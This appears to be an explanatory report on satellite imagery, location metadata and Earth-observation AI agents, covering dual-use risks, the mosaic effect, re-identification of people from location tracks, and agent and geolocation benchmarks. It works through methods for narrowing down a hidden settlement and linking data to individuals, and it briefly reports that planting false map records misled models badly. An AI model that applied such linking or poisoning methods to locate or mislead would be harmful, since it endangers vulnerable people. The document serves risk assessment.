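# Satellite imagery, location and time data, and AI agents: privacy and dual-use risks, and what restricting access can do

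## Satellite images, their metadata and the agents that read them

Earth observation means collecting and analysing images and measurements of the Earth's surface from satellites or aircraft. Governments once did this work, much of it in secret, but private operators now run more of the satellites. The OECD's *Expanding access to satellite earth observation data* (2026) cites a US Geological Survey count of 472 Earth-observation satellites in orbit in 2024, 270 run by private operators and 202 by governments. The World Food Programme uses maps made from such images to estimate needs where census data are poor, and conservation groups use them to find fresh logging in the Amazon. AI does a growing share of the image analysis, and the newest systems can find the images, analyse them and write up the result in response to one typed request.

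### Pixels and resolution

A satellite image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one brightness measurement for a patch of ground, or one for each colour band. Spatial resolution is the width of that patch, such as 30 centimetres or 10 metres, so a smaller number means a finer image.

Dividing an object's size by the image's resolution shows roughly what a viewer can hope to see. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a vehicle 5 metres long and 2 metres wide spans about 17 pixels by 7, over a hundred in all, which is enough to tell a lorry from a car. At 3 metres, it is less than 2 pixels long and appears as a smudge at best. At 10 metres, it fills only a tenth of one pixel, so its colour blends into that of the road around it.

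The calculation is a guide to recognising objects, and detecting them takes less detail. A bright metal roof can lighten a pixel much wider than the roof, and a new road or a large parking area shows up at 10 metres even though no single vehicle does. The designers of Sentinel-2, the European satellites that supply most free 10-metre images, had patches of about one hectare in mind, according to eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2*. A hectare is a hundred pixels at that resolution.

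### Optical images, radar images and revisit time

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, as a camera does, but usually in more bands than the eye can see. Sentinel-2 has 13 bands, some in the infrared, where healthy plants are bright and water is nearly black. Optical sensors need daylight and a clear sky.

Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud because they send out radio waves and build the image from the echoes. Most technical writing calls the technique that makes these images sharp SAR, short for synthetic aperture radar. Radar images are harder to read than optical ones because they are grainy and colourless, and their brightness depends on shape and roughness. A metal fence may shine, while a calm lake looks black because smooth water reflects the pulse away from the satellite.

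Revisit time is the interval between two chances to photograph the same place, and adding satellites shortens it. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), one Sentinel-2 satellite returns every 10 days, and two on the same orbit return every 5. Clouds can block an optical sensor's view on any pass. If they hide a place on half of all passes, and each pass is independent of the last, the probability of three cloudy passes in a row is one in eight, so an observer who relies on the Sentinel-2 pair will sometimes wait two weeks or more for a clear view.

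There is a separate delay between an image's capture and its publication. *About Maps and Satellites*, a guide from the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, warns researchers not to confuse the two delays, since publication times vary widely between platforms and are often poorly documented. Landsat, the long-running American programme, has a short and clearly documented delay. In *Landsat 8-9 Operational Land Imager and Thermal Infrared Sensor* (2020), USGS promises new images within six hours. Landsat's two satellites pass over a place every eight days between them, so the latest public Landsat image of any spot is at most about eight days and six hours old, cloud permitting.

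### Metadata and the catalogue

Every image comes with metadata that records the area covered, the time of capture, the sensor and the viewing conditions. A course page by tuyenhavan reproduces part of the metadata for a Sentinel-2 image. It gives the capture time to the millisecond (10:17:19.024 on 28 September 2023), the directions in which the sensor was looking and the satellite was travelling, and the cloud cover, which was under one per cent. Landsat images also have a layer that flags pixels where cloud, water or snow may spoil a measurement.

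Location is most of what the customer is paying for in a satellite image, unlike in an ordinary photograph, where stripping the hidden location tag goes some way to solving the privacy problem. A satellite image without its place and date is of little use for measuring anything. The best-processed Landsat images sit within about 12 metres of their true position on the ground, less than the width of one pixel, so anyone can lay one over a street map or last year's image and the features line up.

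The metadata also make the archive searchable. Many suppliers now describe their images in a shared format, which the Open Geospatial Consortium, a standards body, published as the *SpatioTemporal Asset Catalog (STAC) Community Standard* (2025). According to STAC's documentation, each entry holds the outline of the area, the time, a small preview and links to the full data. Users can therefore search without knowing file names or satellite orbits. They draw a rectangle, pick a range of dates, perhaps set a limit on cloud cover, and get back a list. A one-month search of an ordinary-sized rectangle returns about six dates from the two Sentinel-2 satellites. A program can write the same query as easily as a person can, which opened the archive to AI agents.

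### Who supplies the images

Two public programmes, Copernicus and Landsat, provide the free tier. All images and measurements from the Sentinel satellites, part of the European Union's Copernicus programme, are free to users, according to DLR, the German space agency. The Group on Earth Observations' *From open data to empowering global Insights* puts the main Copernicus archive at more than 80 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and its registered users at more than 322,000. Landsat's images are coarser, but its record covers more than fifty years. Its next satellite, due for launch in 2031, will have 10-metre resolution in its main bands, according to USGS's *Landsat 10*, and the data will stay free and open.

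The tier above free imagery consists of companies that photograph very wide areas often, at medium resolution. Planet Labs is the best known. Its small satellites cover most of the world's land about once a day at roughly 3 metres. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding* reported that the company is also trying to speed up the arrival of Owl, a new generation of wide-area satellites.

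The most detailed satellite images come from companies that point a satellite at a place chosen by a paying customer. Optical images at 30-centimetre resolution are a standard product, listed for example on the reseller Apollo Mapping's page *The 30-cm, 8-band WorldView Legion Constellation*, and the same reseller offers 25-centimetre images from another fleet. Radar images, once less detailed than optical ones, are now available at finer resolution. ICEYE, a Finnish company, began selling radar images with a resolution of up to 16 centimetres in September 2025 (ICEYE, 2025). In November 2026 it announced a satellite designed for 11-centimetre resolution (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*). According to ESA's *About ICEYE*, 82 satellites had been launched for the company's fleet as of 2026.

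| Supplier | Sensor | Finest resolution | Revisit time | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Optical | 15 m in one band, 30 m in the others | 8 days | Free |
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | 5 days | Free |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar | About 5 by 20 m | 6 days | Free |
| Planet Labs, daily fleet | Optical | About 3 m | About a day | Paid |
| WorldView Legion | Optical | 30 cm | Depends on the order | Paid |
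| ICEYE, fourth generation | Radar | 16 cm | Depends on the order | Paid |

The Sentinel-1 figure for revisit time reflects a change of satellites in June 2026, which ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026) describes. Actual coverage is less even than nominal coverage. Bellingcat notes that many mapping platforms blur state facilities or show them only at low resolution, and that conflict areas are especially likely to be missing.

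### What an agent does

For years, the usual AI tool in this field did one job, such as outlining buildings or flagging methane plumes, on images a person gave it. An Earth-observation agent is an AI model that chooses and runs tools to fetch, compare and interpret satellite data in several steps. A person asks a question, and the agent decides which images are needed to answer it.

*Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, in which a language model can call 104 tools, small programs for jobs such as masking cloud, detecting objects or finding a trend in a series. The model calls a tool, adds the result to its memory, works out what is still missing and calls the next tool, repeating this until it has an answer. In the paper's notation, the model draws its action at step *t* from π(*aₜ* | *g*, *mₜ*), where *g* is the goal and *mₜ* is the record of every earlier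 action and result. The paper's test questions need 5.4 steps on average.

A water manager might ask such an agent how much the Tarnbeck reservoir, an invented lake, has shrunk since October 2023. The agent looks up the reservoir and draws a rectangle around it. The first image shows that the rectangle cuts off the northern arm, so the agent enlarges it. It then searches the catalogue for October images from each year and finds a clear Sentinel-2 image for 2023.

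To find the water in that image, the agent computes a water index for every pixel. The usual one is (*G* − *N*) / (*G* + *N*), where *G* is the brightness in green light and *N* the brightness in near-infrared. Water reflects some green and almost no infrared. A water pixel with *G* = 0.08 and *N* = 0.02 scores 0.6, while dry lake bed with *G* = 0.15 and *N* = 0.25 scores −0.25. The agent classifies 412,000 pixels as water. Each covers 100 square metres, so the lake covered 41.2 square kilometres.

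October 2026 was cloudy throughout, so the agent switches to a Sentinel-1 radar image, runs a water detector suited to radar, and gets 30.9 square kilometres. A careful agent would then check whether the change of sensor explains part of the gap between the two figures. It runs the same detector on a radar image from October 2023 and gets 41.6. The two sensors' figures for October 2023 differ by 0.4 square kilometres, while the lake has lost more than 10. The agent writes that the reservoir has shrunk by about a quarter, and lists the images it used.

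A trained analyst could do all of this in an afternoon, and none of the tools is new. But the agent's user doesn't need to know which satellite to use, how to query the catalogue or what a water index is. The agent can also work at a volume that people cannot match. In *The future of Earth observation*, David interviewed Viktor Stoyanov of the satellite company Space42, who called AI the only practical way to work through what a fleet of radar satellites sends down. Stoyanov has such services to sell, but the volume of new data supports his point. According to its annual report, the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem (2025) published more than 34 million new Sentinel products in 2024, over 90,000 a day.

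### The same steps for a harmful purpose

The rectangle could instead cover a valley near Varrow, an invented town, where several thousand people who fled an armed group have put up shelters. Someone asks the agent whether the settlement is still there and how much it has grown since the spring. The agent chooses the area, fetches earlier images, uses radar when cloud blocks the view, runs a shelter detector instead of a water detector, and writes an answer with a location, a date and a size. A relief agency could use that answer to decide how many water trucks to send, and the armed group could use it to find the people who fled.

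This is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. The OECD gives the example of satellites that track illegal fishing, which can often detect troop movements too. The Varrow case is harder because the two requests may match word for word. The tools run in the same order on the same files, and the answer is equally accurate for both people. The requests differ in who is asking and what that person will do next, neither of which appears in an image or its metadata.

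Coarse images offer less protection than the vehicle example might suggest. A shelter 4 metres square fills about a sixth of a 10-metre pixel, so nobody could pick it out. But several hundred shelters on freshly cleared ground make a pale patch many pixels wide, and the free satellites pass over it every few days. *EO-Gym* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for agents that read satellite images, treats widening the area, going back in time and changing sensor as basic moves, and an agent can do all three as readily with free data as with paid data.

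Whoever holds an image, dataset, model or service usually has to decide what to do about this. Suppose the relief agency has bought a 30-centimetre image of the valley. Its staff trace every shelter by hand to make a dataset, train a detection model on it, and run a web service where colleagues in other agencies can question an agent connected to the model. The agency must choose who gets each of the four and in what form. It could publish the image at once, after three months, or at a tenth of the detail. It could share the dataset without coordinates, give the model only to applicants it has checked, or keep the service open and refuse some questions. Satellite companies, university laboratories and AI developers face the same choice, often knowing less than the agency does about who lives in the valley.

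## Working out what an image reveals once it is joined to other data

Suppose the relief agency from the Varrow example is deciding about a second image, which it wants to print in a public report. The image shows a settlement that attackers burned in Ardova, an invented country. Some residents have come back, and they told the agency's staff what happened on condition that nobody outside would learn which settlement it was. The picture shows scorched roofs, a bend in a river and a dirt airstrip, none of which looks secret.

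The danger comes from linking, which means joining an image to other data through a shared place or time. A list of airstrips, a river map and a news story about a week of fires are each harmless alone, but combined with the image they may narrow the possible settlements to one. This is the mosaic effect, in which combining individually harmless pieces discloses something sensitive. To judge whether an image is safe to print, the agency therefore has to find out what data other people hold as well as examine the image itself.

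### Listing the fields and the outside sources

The agency should start by listing every field in the release, including the pixels, the capture time and the sensor name. Text in file names and captions is easier to overlook. File names often contain a date or an area code, and the agency's draft caption mentions that the settlement lies on a river, burned between two given dates and has an airstrip nearby.

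Next comes a list of outside sources that share a place or a time with any of those fields.

| Outside source | What it shares with the image | What the join can add |
|---|---|---|
| Street and land-use maps | Place | The name and purpose of a building |
| Ship and aircraft signals | Place and time | The identity of a vessel or aircraft |
| News reports | Place, time or both | What happened, and to whom |
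| Posted photographs | Place, time or both | Faces, signs and a view from the ground |
| Property registers | Place | The owner's name |
| Fitness and phone tracks | Place and time | Who was there and where they went next |

Posted photographs belong on the list even when they have no location tag, because AI models can often work out where they were taken. The agency's own earlier publications belong on it too. If last year's report named the district where its staff were working, a reader can combine it with the new one.

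In *GeoArbiter*, Li (2026) showed three open AI models 28,087 satellite images and asked them to pick the purpose of the main facility in each from four options. The models were right 59 to 71 per cent of the time from the image alone. Li then used each image's coordinates to find nearby entries in OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers, and added them to the question, which raised accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points. Giving the models only the latitude and longitude added less than 2 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the map entries.

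The records most often corrected wrong answers about places of worship, emergency services, petrol stations and schools. Satellite images show a building's roof but not what happens inside. In one of Li's cases, a model mistook a police facility for a stadium until a map entry identified it correctly. Li recommends access controls because the same lookup can support surveillance.

### Counting the places that still fit

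With both lists in hand, the agency can estimate how many places a reader would be left with. If *N* is the number of places it could be at the start, and each *f* is the fraction of places that fit one clue, then the number of candidates is

*k* = *N* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃

Ardova has 40,000 settlements. Of these, 5 per cent are on a river, 2 per cent burned between the two dates and 10 per cent are near an airstrip. Filtering by river leaves 2,000 candidates, adding the fire leaves 40, and adding the airstrip leaves 4.

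A reader could look at all four places in free images in an afternoon, and an armed group could visit them. Four is also only an average. The true settlement always fits its own description, so the description identifies it only if no other settlement fits. If coincidental matches fall at random, the chance that there are none is about *e*^(−*k*), which is 2 per cent when *k* is 4. One more clue that only one settlement in twenty shares would reduce *k* to 0.2 and raise that chance to 82 per cent. The bend in the river could easily be such a clue.

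The multiplication is only correct if the clues are independent, and in geography they rarely are. People build airstrips on flat ground, which is often beside a river. Attackers who travel by boat burn the settlements they can reach by boat. To allow for this, each fraction has to come from the places that passed the earlier tests:

*k* = *N* × P(river) × P(burned, given river) × P(airstrip, given river and burned)

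Suppose 5 per cent of the river settlements burned, instead of 2 per cent, and 30 per cent of those are near an airstrip. Then *k* is 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.30, or 30. Clues that tend to occur together partly repeat each other, so the simple formula makes the settlement look easier to find than it is. When clues seldom occur together, the formula makes the settlement look harder to find than it is, which is the dangerous error for the agency. If most of Ardova's airstrips are on a dry plateau, and only 1 per cent of the 40 burned river settlements are near an airstrip, *k* is 0.4 instead of the 4 that the simple formula gives.

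If the agency has the maps, it should overlay them and count the remaining candidates. If it has to guess the fractions, it should try several plausible sets and plan for the lowest count. Even a high count may not be enough. If all 30 candidates belong to the same small ethnic group, someone who wants to harm that group doesn't need to know which of the 30 is in the picture.

### What time adds

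A date is usually one of the strongest clues in a release, so its precision deserves as much thought as that of a coordinate. Suppose the two dates in the caption are a year apart. If the agency gave the exact week instead, and fires were spread evenly over the year, the burned fraction would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, and *k* from 4 to less than 0.1.

A series of images can also show things that a single image cannot. Ten pictures of a warehouse may show that lorries come on Thursdays, so an observer can predict when people will be there to meet or to attack. A series can also show roughly when people arrived at a site, which is some time between the last clear image without shelters and the first one with them. If the news reported an attack 40 kilometres away that week, the observer can make a good guess about who the new arrivals are. Abandonment takes longer to see,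 because paths fade and roofs fall in gradually, but a rough date may still match an eviction or an epidemic.

The bracket is tighter when the observer gets clear views more often. If cloud hides a place on a share *c* of passes, and the passes are independent, the chance of at least one clear view in *n* passes is 1 − *c*ⁿ. At 60 per cent cloud, one pass has a 40 per cent chance of a clear view, and five daily passes have a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of at least one. A gathering that lasts five days will therefore probably show up in daily images, but the Sentinel-2 pair, which passes once in that time, has only a 40 per cent chance of a clear view.

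Cloudy days tend to cluster, however, so the passes aren't really independent. If 60 per cent of days are still cloudy overall, but a cloudy day has an 85 per cent chance of being followed by another, the chance of five cloudy days in a row is 0.6 × 0.85⁴, or 31 per cent, and the chance of a clear view drops to 69 per cent. It could be much lower in a rainy season. Cloud therefore gives some protection against optical imaging, but none against an observer who can use radar.

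### Whether deleting the coordinates hides the place

An overhead image can sometimes be located even after its coordinates are deleted, because anyone with a public satellite map of the region can search it for the matching place, by eye or with software. Many people who share images still rely on deleting the coordinates to hide the location.

The best evidence comes from photographs that astronauts take from the International Space Station. These have no coordinates, because the astronauts point the camera by hand. *AstroLoc* (Berton, Stoken and Masone, 2025) matched such photographs against a satellite map of the whole Earth, cut into 881,000 images. The top match was correct for 86.9 per cent of the photographs, compared with 40.3 per cent for an earlier system. The correct place was among the top hundred matches for 96.8 per cent.

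Other software can then check a shortlist. In a test where the shortlist already existed, *LoRetta* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) correctly placed 97.5 per cent of the localizable photographs. It placed 99.4 per cent of those with less than 40 per cent cloud and 93.5 per cent of the cloudier ones.

These results don't transfer directly to the agency's picture. About 95 per cent of the astronaut photographs in the AstroLoc data cover more than 239 square kilometres, enough to show a coastline or a whole valley, while the agency's image covers perhaps one square kilometre. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) describes a test on small aerial images from across the United States, each about 270 metres wide. The models had no map to search and had to guess each location. OpenAI's o4-mini did poorly, placing none of the images within 1 kilometre of the right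 location, 4.6 per cent within 25 kilometres and 23 per cent within 200 kilometres.

That zero is not reassuring, because several generations of models have appeared since o4-mini and a determined searcher would use a map. But the two tests differ in both picture size and map use, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to either. Neither test covers the case the agency cares about most, a small, detailed picture and a searcher with a detailed map of the right country.

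Accuracy also depends on terrain. When Berton and colleagues limited the search to one region at a time, the first guess was right for 94.6 per cent of photographs around the Alps but only about 84 per cent around the Gobi desert and the Amazon. Work on drones that navigate by camera suggests a similar pattern. *SASGeo* (2026) warns that forests, deserts, snow fields and open water may remain hard to place, and *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026), which tested views of four cities, found lower errors among low buildings and small green spaces.

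So deletion helps most when the picture is small, the ground is featureless and nothing else in the release narrows the search. People tend to miss the last condition. Berton and colleagues point out that combining the time of an astronaut's photograph with the station's known orbit cuts the search area from 510 million square kilometres to 20 million. In the candidate formula, the timestamp alone gives an *f* of 0.04. Most imaging satellites see a far narrower strip than an astronaut at a window, so the time and the sensor's name together can narrow the search much further.

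The agency would achieve very little by deleting the coordinates but keeping the caption. The caption narrows the location to about four places, which a person can compare with the picture by eye. Cutting the caption wouldn't be enough either, because the picture shows the river bend, the burned roofs and the airstrip.

Deleting coordinates is more useful for a large dataset. Li's lookup requires coordinates as its key, so someone with 100,000 images and no coordinates would have to work out the location of each image before joining it to other data. That is a real obstacle to casual linking in bulk, but a weak one for someone interested in a single settlement.

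### The Strava heat map

The best-known case of the mosaic effect in location data involves Strava, an app that runners and cyclists use to record their routes. Strava published a world map of its users' combined activity, drawn from 13 trillion GPS points, with no names on it. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian conflict analyst, noticed that American military bases stood out on the map. According to Fortune (2018), so many people wore trackers in North America and Europe that their routes were hard to tell apart by eye, but in the war zones few people wore them except soldiers and aid workers.

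Combining many people's data can hide each person in the crowd, as it did in Central Park. In an empty desert there was no crowd, so a soldier's run around the same loop every morning showed up as a bright line on a black background that followed the layout of the base.

According to Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018), people could already find most of these sites in satellite images, and local reporters had written about many of them. The heat map added information about which paths people used and how heavily. Bellingcat advised researchers to interpret any bright spot by checking it against older satellite images. It did this for one military site and found rapid construction since 2014.

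A third source, the public leaderboards on Strava's website for popular stretches of road, supplied names. Boing Boing (2018), quoting The Guardian, reported that the leaderboard for a 600-metre stretch outside one airbase gave the full names of more than 50 service members who had been stationed there. Anyone could link these names to the routes on the heat map and the buildings in the images using only their shared location.

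Users could turn off data sharing, but this is a weak defence against a combined map, because other soldiers' runs would still have outlined the base where a soldier who opted out lived. Subramanian and Jain (2026), in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, point out that no single user meant to reveal the layout of a base, but their combined tracks did.

### How few points single out a person

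Some datasets keep each person's track separate and replace the name with a number. The candidate formula works for these too, with phones in place of settlements. Suppose a city has a million phones, and each known point, such as "near the station at eight on Monday", fits one phone in a hundred. If the points are independent, an average of 100 phones will fit two points by chance and 0.01 will fit four, so a phone that fits all four is almost certainly the only one.

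In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues tested this on real phone records. Four points were enough to tell the vast majority of people apart, according to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* gives the figure as 95 per cent.

Even when a track is unique in a dataset, someone can put a name to it only if they know a few of its points from another source. That is often easy, because neighbours and colleagues know where a person lives and works. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* also describes an earlier study that found home and work addresses could be enough to identify up to 35 per cent of a network's users.

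Photographs can also supply location and time points. After New York's taxi records became public, people matched them with press photographs of celebrities taking cabs. The photographs often showed the cab's identification number, so people could find those passengers' trips in the data.

A satellite image can serve the same purpose as the press photograph. It almost never shows who somebody is, but it gives a place and an exact time. If an image shows a car outside a clinic at 10:17, anyone who has phone location tracks can look up which phones were there. Subramanian and Jain note that data brokers can legally collect and sell such tracks, and that a GPS log is enough to work out a person's home and workplace, even if the person only agreed to fitness tracking.

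The 95 per cent figure does not hold for every dataset. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75 per cent of people in phone records from Shenzhen, and that adding more points raised the share only to about 80 per cent. People who seldom use their phones leave fewer points to match.

Being in a larger dataset protects people from re-identification less than one might hope. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports a risk of at least 22 per cent for records that give location to about a square kilometre and time to the hour. The United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data considers a risk of up to 5 per cent acceptable. The paper also cites earlier findings that making places and times less precise does little to lower the risk. This fits the formula, since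 an observer can offset the larger *f* of a less precise point by finding one or two more points.

### When the links are false or out of date

All of this assumes that the outside data are right, and often they aren't. Bellingcat's guide to the Strava map describes a bright patch of activity in the Atlantic at latitude zero, longitude zero, almost certainly created by users with fake coordinates. It also describes a pentagon in the Nevada desert that looked like a secret base but was the Burning Man festival. A large training ground that thousands of soldiers had passed through barely appeared on the map, apparently because few of them used the app.

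Errors in the data can make a searcher miss the right settlement. Suppose each of the three clues about the burned settlement is independently right 90 per cent of the time. All three are then right only 73 per cent of the time, and in the other 27 per cent a searcher who requires all three to match rules out the true settlement. A searcher who suspects errors can instead keep every settlement that fits at least two of the clues. With the original fractions, the list grows from 4 settlements to about 312, and the chance that it includes the true one rises to 97 per cent. An armed group could not visit that many settlements, but software could check them in images, so errors in the data mostly add work to the search.

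Li's experiment gives a rough idea of how often real records mislead models. Adding map entries changed 18 to 28 per cent of the models' answers, depending on the model. Of the changed answers, 72 to 77 per cent went from wrong to right, and 10 or 11 per cent went from right to wrong.

Deliberate falsehoods did far more damage. Li added fake records of features that were visibly absent from an image, such as a helipad. Accuracy fell from 89 to 72 per cent for one model and from 88 to 37 per cent for another. Planting false records could therefore mislead an agent quite badly, but the agency can hardly count on anyone having done so for its settlement.

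Old records were less of a problem than one would expect. Li's images dated from 2002 to 2017 and the map from 2026. That gap could have produced false links, but in a small audit, 93.9 per cent of the features that volunteers had mapped after the image was taken were already visible in it. The ground had mostly stayed the same while volunteers added to the map. Berton and colleagues found something similar with Space Shuttle photographs from the early 1980s, where their system's first guess on a modern map was right for 82 per cent of the photographs. Shelters and camps change much faster than schools and coastlines, so an old record of displaced people may well be wrong.

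A wrong link can also cause harm. If the armed group settles on the wrong one of the four candidates, the people who live there will suffer because of a picture of somewhere else. The agency promised only the returned residents that nobody would find their settlement, but its decision also puts people in the other three at risk.

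## Testing how much an AI agent adds

A patient person with free maps could find the burned settlement in Ardova without an AI agent. When the relief agency decides who may use its web service, it therefore has to judge what the agent lets people do that they could not do, or could not do as easily, with ordinary tools.

How much an AI agent adds depends on who is using it. A trained analyst mostly saves time, but someone who has never searched an image catalogue may gain a new ability, as may a small group facing a search that would take half a year by hand. Most published tests measure only how often an agent gets the right answer by itself. Those scores are still useful for judging what a beginner would get, since a beginner can't spot the agent's mistakes.

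### EO-Gym

EO-Gym, the test environment from May 2026, is one of the more detailed of these tests. Ma and colleagues built a store of more than 660,000 files that an agent can search by place, time and sensor, and supplied 35 tools for jobs such as cropping an image, detecting objects and computing a water index. The file names are meaningless codes, so an agent can't read a place or date from them.

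The test has 1,436 human-checked tasks in six families, ranging from counting objects to judging disaster damage. An agent may make up to 15 tool calls before it answers. Another AI model then marks the answer right or wrong. It agreed with human graders on 92 per cent of a sample of 600.

The main score is Pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts is right. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them are right, the estimate for *k* attempts is

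Pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose a model tries a task ten times and is right three times. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, and 35 of them contain only wrong answers, so Pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 0.71. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Pass@1 for the same model is only 0.3, which is closer to what a beginner would get. The researchers can identify a correct answer because they have an answer key, but a user who gets three different answers about a valley can't tell which is right without checking.

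Ma and colleagues tested ten existing models, five from the open Qwen family and five that OpenAI or Google host. They then fine-tuned one of the smallest, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, by continuing its training on 7,642 examples of this one kind of work. GPT-4.1 wrote the examples and GPT-5.1 checked them, so the small model learned largely from bigger ones. The training ran on a single machine with four chips.

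| Task family (Pass@3) | 4-billion model before tuning | After tuning | Best of the other nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.67 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Comparing dates | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.50 (GPT-5.1) |
| Disaster damage | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.59 (GPT-4.1) |
| Geospatial reasoning | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.68 (GPT-5.1) |
| Visual understanding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.81 (both Gemini models) |
| Navigating an area | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.86 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
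| Counting objects | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.80 (GPT-4.1 mini) |

On a single attempt, tuning raised the overall score from 0.42 to 0.65. The largest gain was in comparing images from different dates, the skill needed to measure how much the settlement near Varrow has grown. Much of that gain seems to come from practice with particular tools. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues trained the model without one group of tools for fetching images from other dates, then tested it on tasks that need them. Pass@3 on those tasks rose only from 0.09 to 0.21.

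The main setting was also easier than real use. To measure planning separately from detection, Ma and colleagues corrected the object detectors' output against the true labels and showed each agent only the tools relevant to its task. With uncorrected output and all 35 tools, the tuned model scored 0.69 and the untuned version 0.48, so most of the advantage remained. They tested only five models this way, which did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro.

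Better instructions can provide some of the benefit of tuning. When the researchers added general advice on gathering evidence to the instructions, GPT-5.1 rose from 0.63 to 0.70, while the tuned model fell to 0.69. A user would probably need to know the field to give that advice.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the hosted models in this test with stronger ones, so the tuned model may no longer be ahead. It still matters to the agency because Ma and colleagues have released it openly, so anyone can get at least that level of help, whatever the agency decides about its own service.

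### Other benchmarks and unnoticed tool errors

Earth-Bench, which Feng and colleagues built to test Earth-Agent, is smaller and focuses more on scientific measurement. Twelve specialists prepared its 248 questions, which draw on 13,729 images, and wrote a worked solution in code for each question. ThinkGeo, a 2025 benchmark with 14 tools, focuses on planning and spatial reasoning. OpenEarthAgent is mainly a training resource, with 24 tools and about 15,700 worked examples.

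*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several models in the same agent design, so that only the model changed. On Earth-Bench, GPT-4o answered 55.2 per cent of the questions correctly, GPT-5 68.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 70.2 per cent. On ThinkGeo, the same three models scored 14.1, 23.6 and 26.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

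Kimi K2.6, the best of the models anyone can download, scored about 3 points below GPT-5.5 on both tests, so someone denied access to the hosted models would lose little by using it instead.

Agents do worse when the data are more mixed. On *TerraBench* (2026), which combines several kinds of Earth-system data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer within the permitted error on 22.9 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21.0 per cent. GPT-5.5's scores range from 21 to 70 per cent depending on the benchmark, so the agency can't use any one score to predict results for its own service.

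Part of the trouble is that tools can be wrong without any sign of it. Liu and colleagues went through 1,229 recorded runs by earlier agents. On Earth-Bench, 88.7 per cent of tasks relied on a tool's reading of the ground, such as an area or a count. In 22.7 per cent of those tasks, at least one reading was wrong although the tool had reported no problem, and in 82.0 per cent of the affected tasks the error reached the final answer. Multiplying the three gives

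0.887 × 0.227 × 0.820 = 0.165

so about one task in six ended in a wrong answer because of an error that nothing had flagged. The same calculation for ThinkGeo gives 35 per cent. In one example, a tool put the area of some small vehicles at 507 square metres because its outline took in a swimming pool. The correct figure was about 33.

To reduce errors, Liu and colleagues have the model check each reading against the image and the tool's intermediate results before relying on it. This cut the share of errors that reached the answer by 21 to 26 percentage points, but more than half still reached it.

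Comparing images from different dates was a particular weakness. In trial runs with GPT-4o, only about a third of the tool calls for detecting change both worked properly and belonged to a task that ended in a right answer, compared with over nine-tenths of the calls for detecting objects to count. The tuned model scored 0.69 on EO-Gym's date comparisons, but it was given corrected tool output, so that score may be too optimistic for a question like the one about Varrow.

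### Locating photographs taken on the ground

People combine satellite images with photographs taken on the ground more often than with any other outside source. If a resident of the Ardova settlement posts a picture of a new well, anyone who can work out where the well is no longer needs to search satellite images for the scorched roofs.

General-purpose AI models became good at working out where a photo was taken without being specially trained to do it. In early 2025, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues tested models on 1,602 Google Street View images from 88 countries (*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, 2025). The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a median error of 183 kilometres, compared with 3,737 kilometres for eight volunteers, including the authors, who had little or no practice. o1 usually got the country right, but it named the correct city only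 14 per cent of the time.

Later models were much more precise. In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models could explore the surroundings before guessing, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 kilometres and named the right city for 50.1 per cent of places. Some of that improvement must come from the test, because the median human error also fell, to 996 kilometres.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the privacy problem more directly. It compared 13 models with 268 people, who had little experience but could search the web, on 500 photographs from California, many of them selfies or taken at private homes. The people placed 6.0 per cent of the photographs within 564 metres, the radius within which California law treats a location as precise. GPT-5 placed 17.4 per cent within that distance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7 per cent.

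Those results suggest that a beginner would do better with a model than without one, but they don't measure that, because the people and the models worked separately. A person using a model might do better than the model alone by rejecting an implausible answer, or worse by trusting the wrong clue.

Extra tools do not always help a model work out where an image was taken. When Jay and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn the camera to see more of the street, its mean error fell by 30.6 per cent over five guesses. When they gave GPT-4o the results of a reverse image search, its mean error nearly doubled. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results when they tested 13 models on 810 images. Web search improved street-level answers by an average of 6.5 per cent for images rich in clues, but it made GPT-4o noticeably worse at picking the right country from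 plainer scenes. The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 56.3 per cent.

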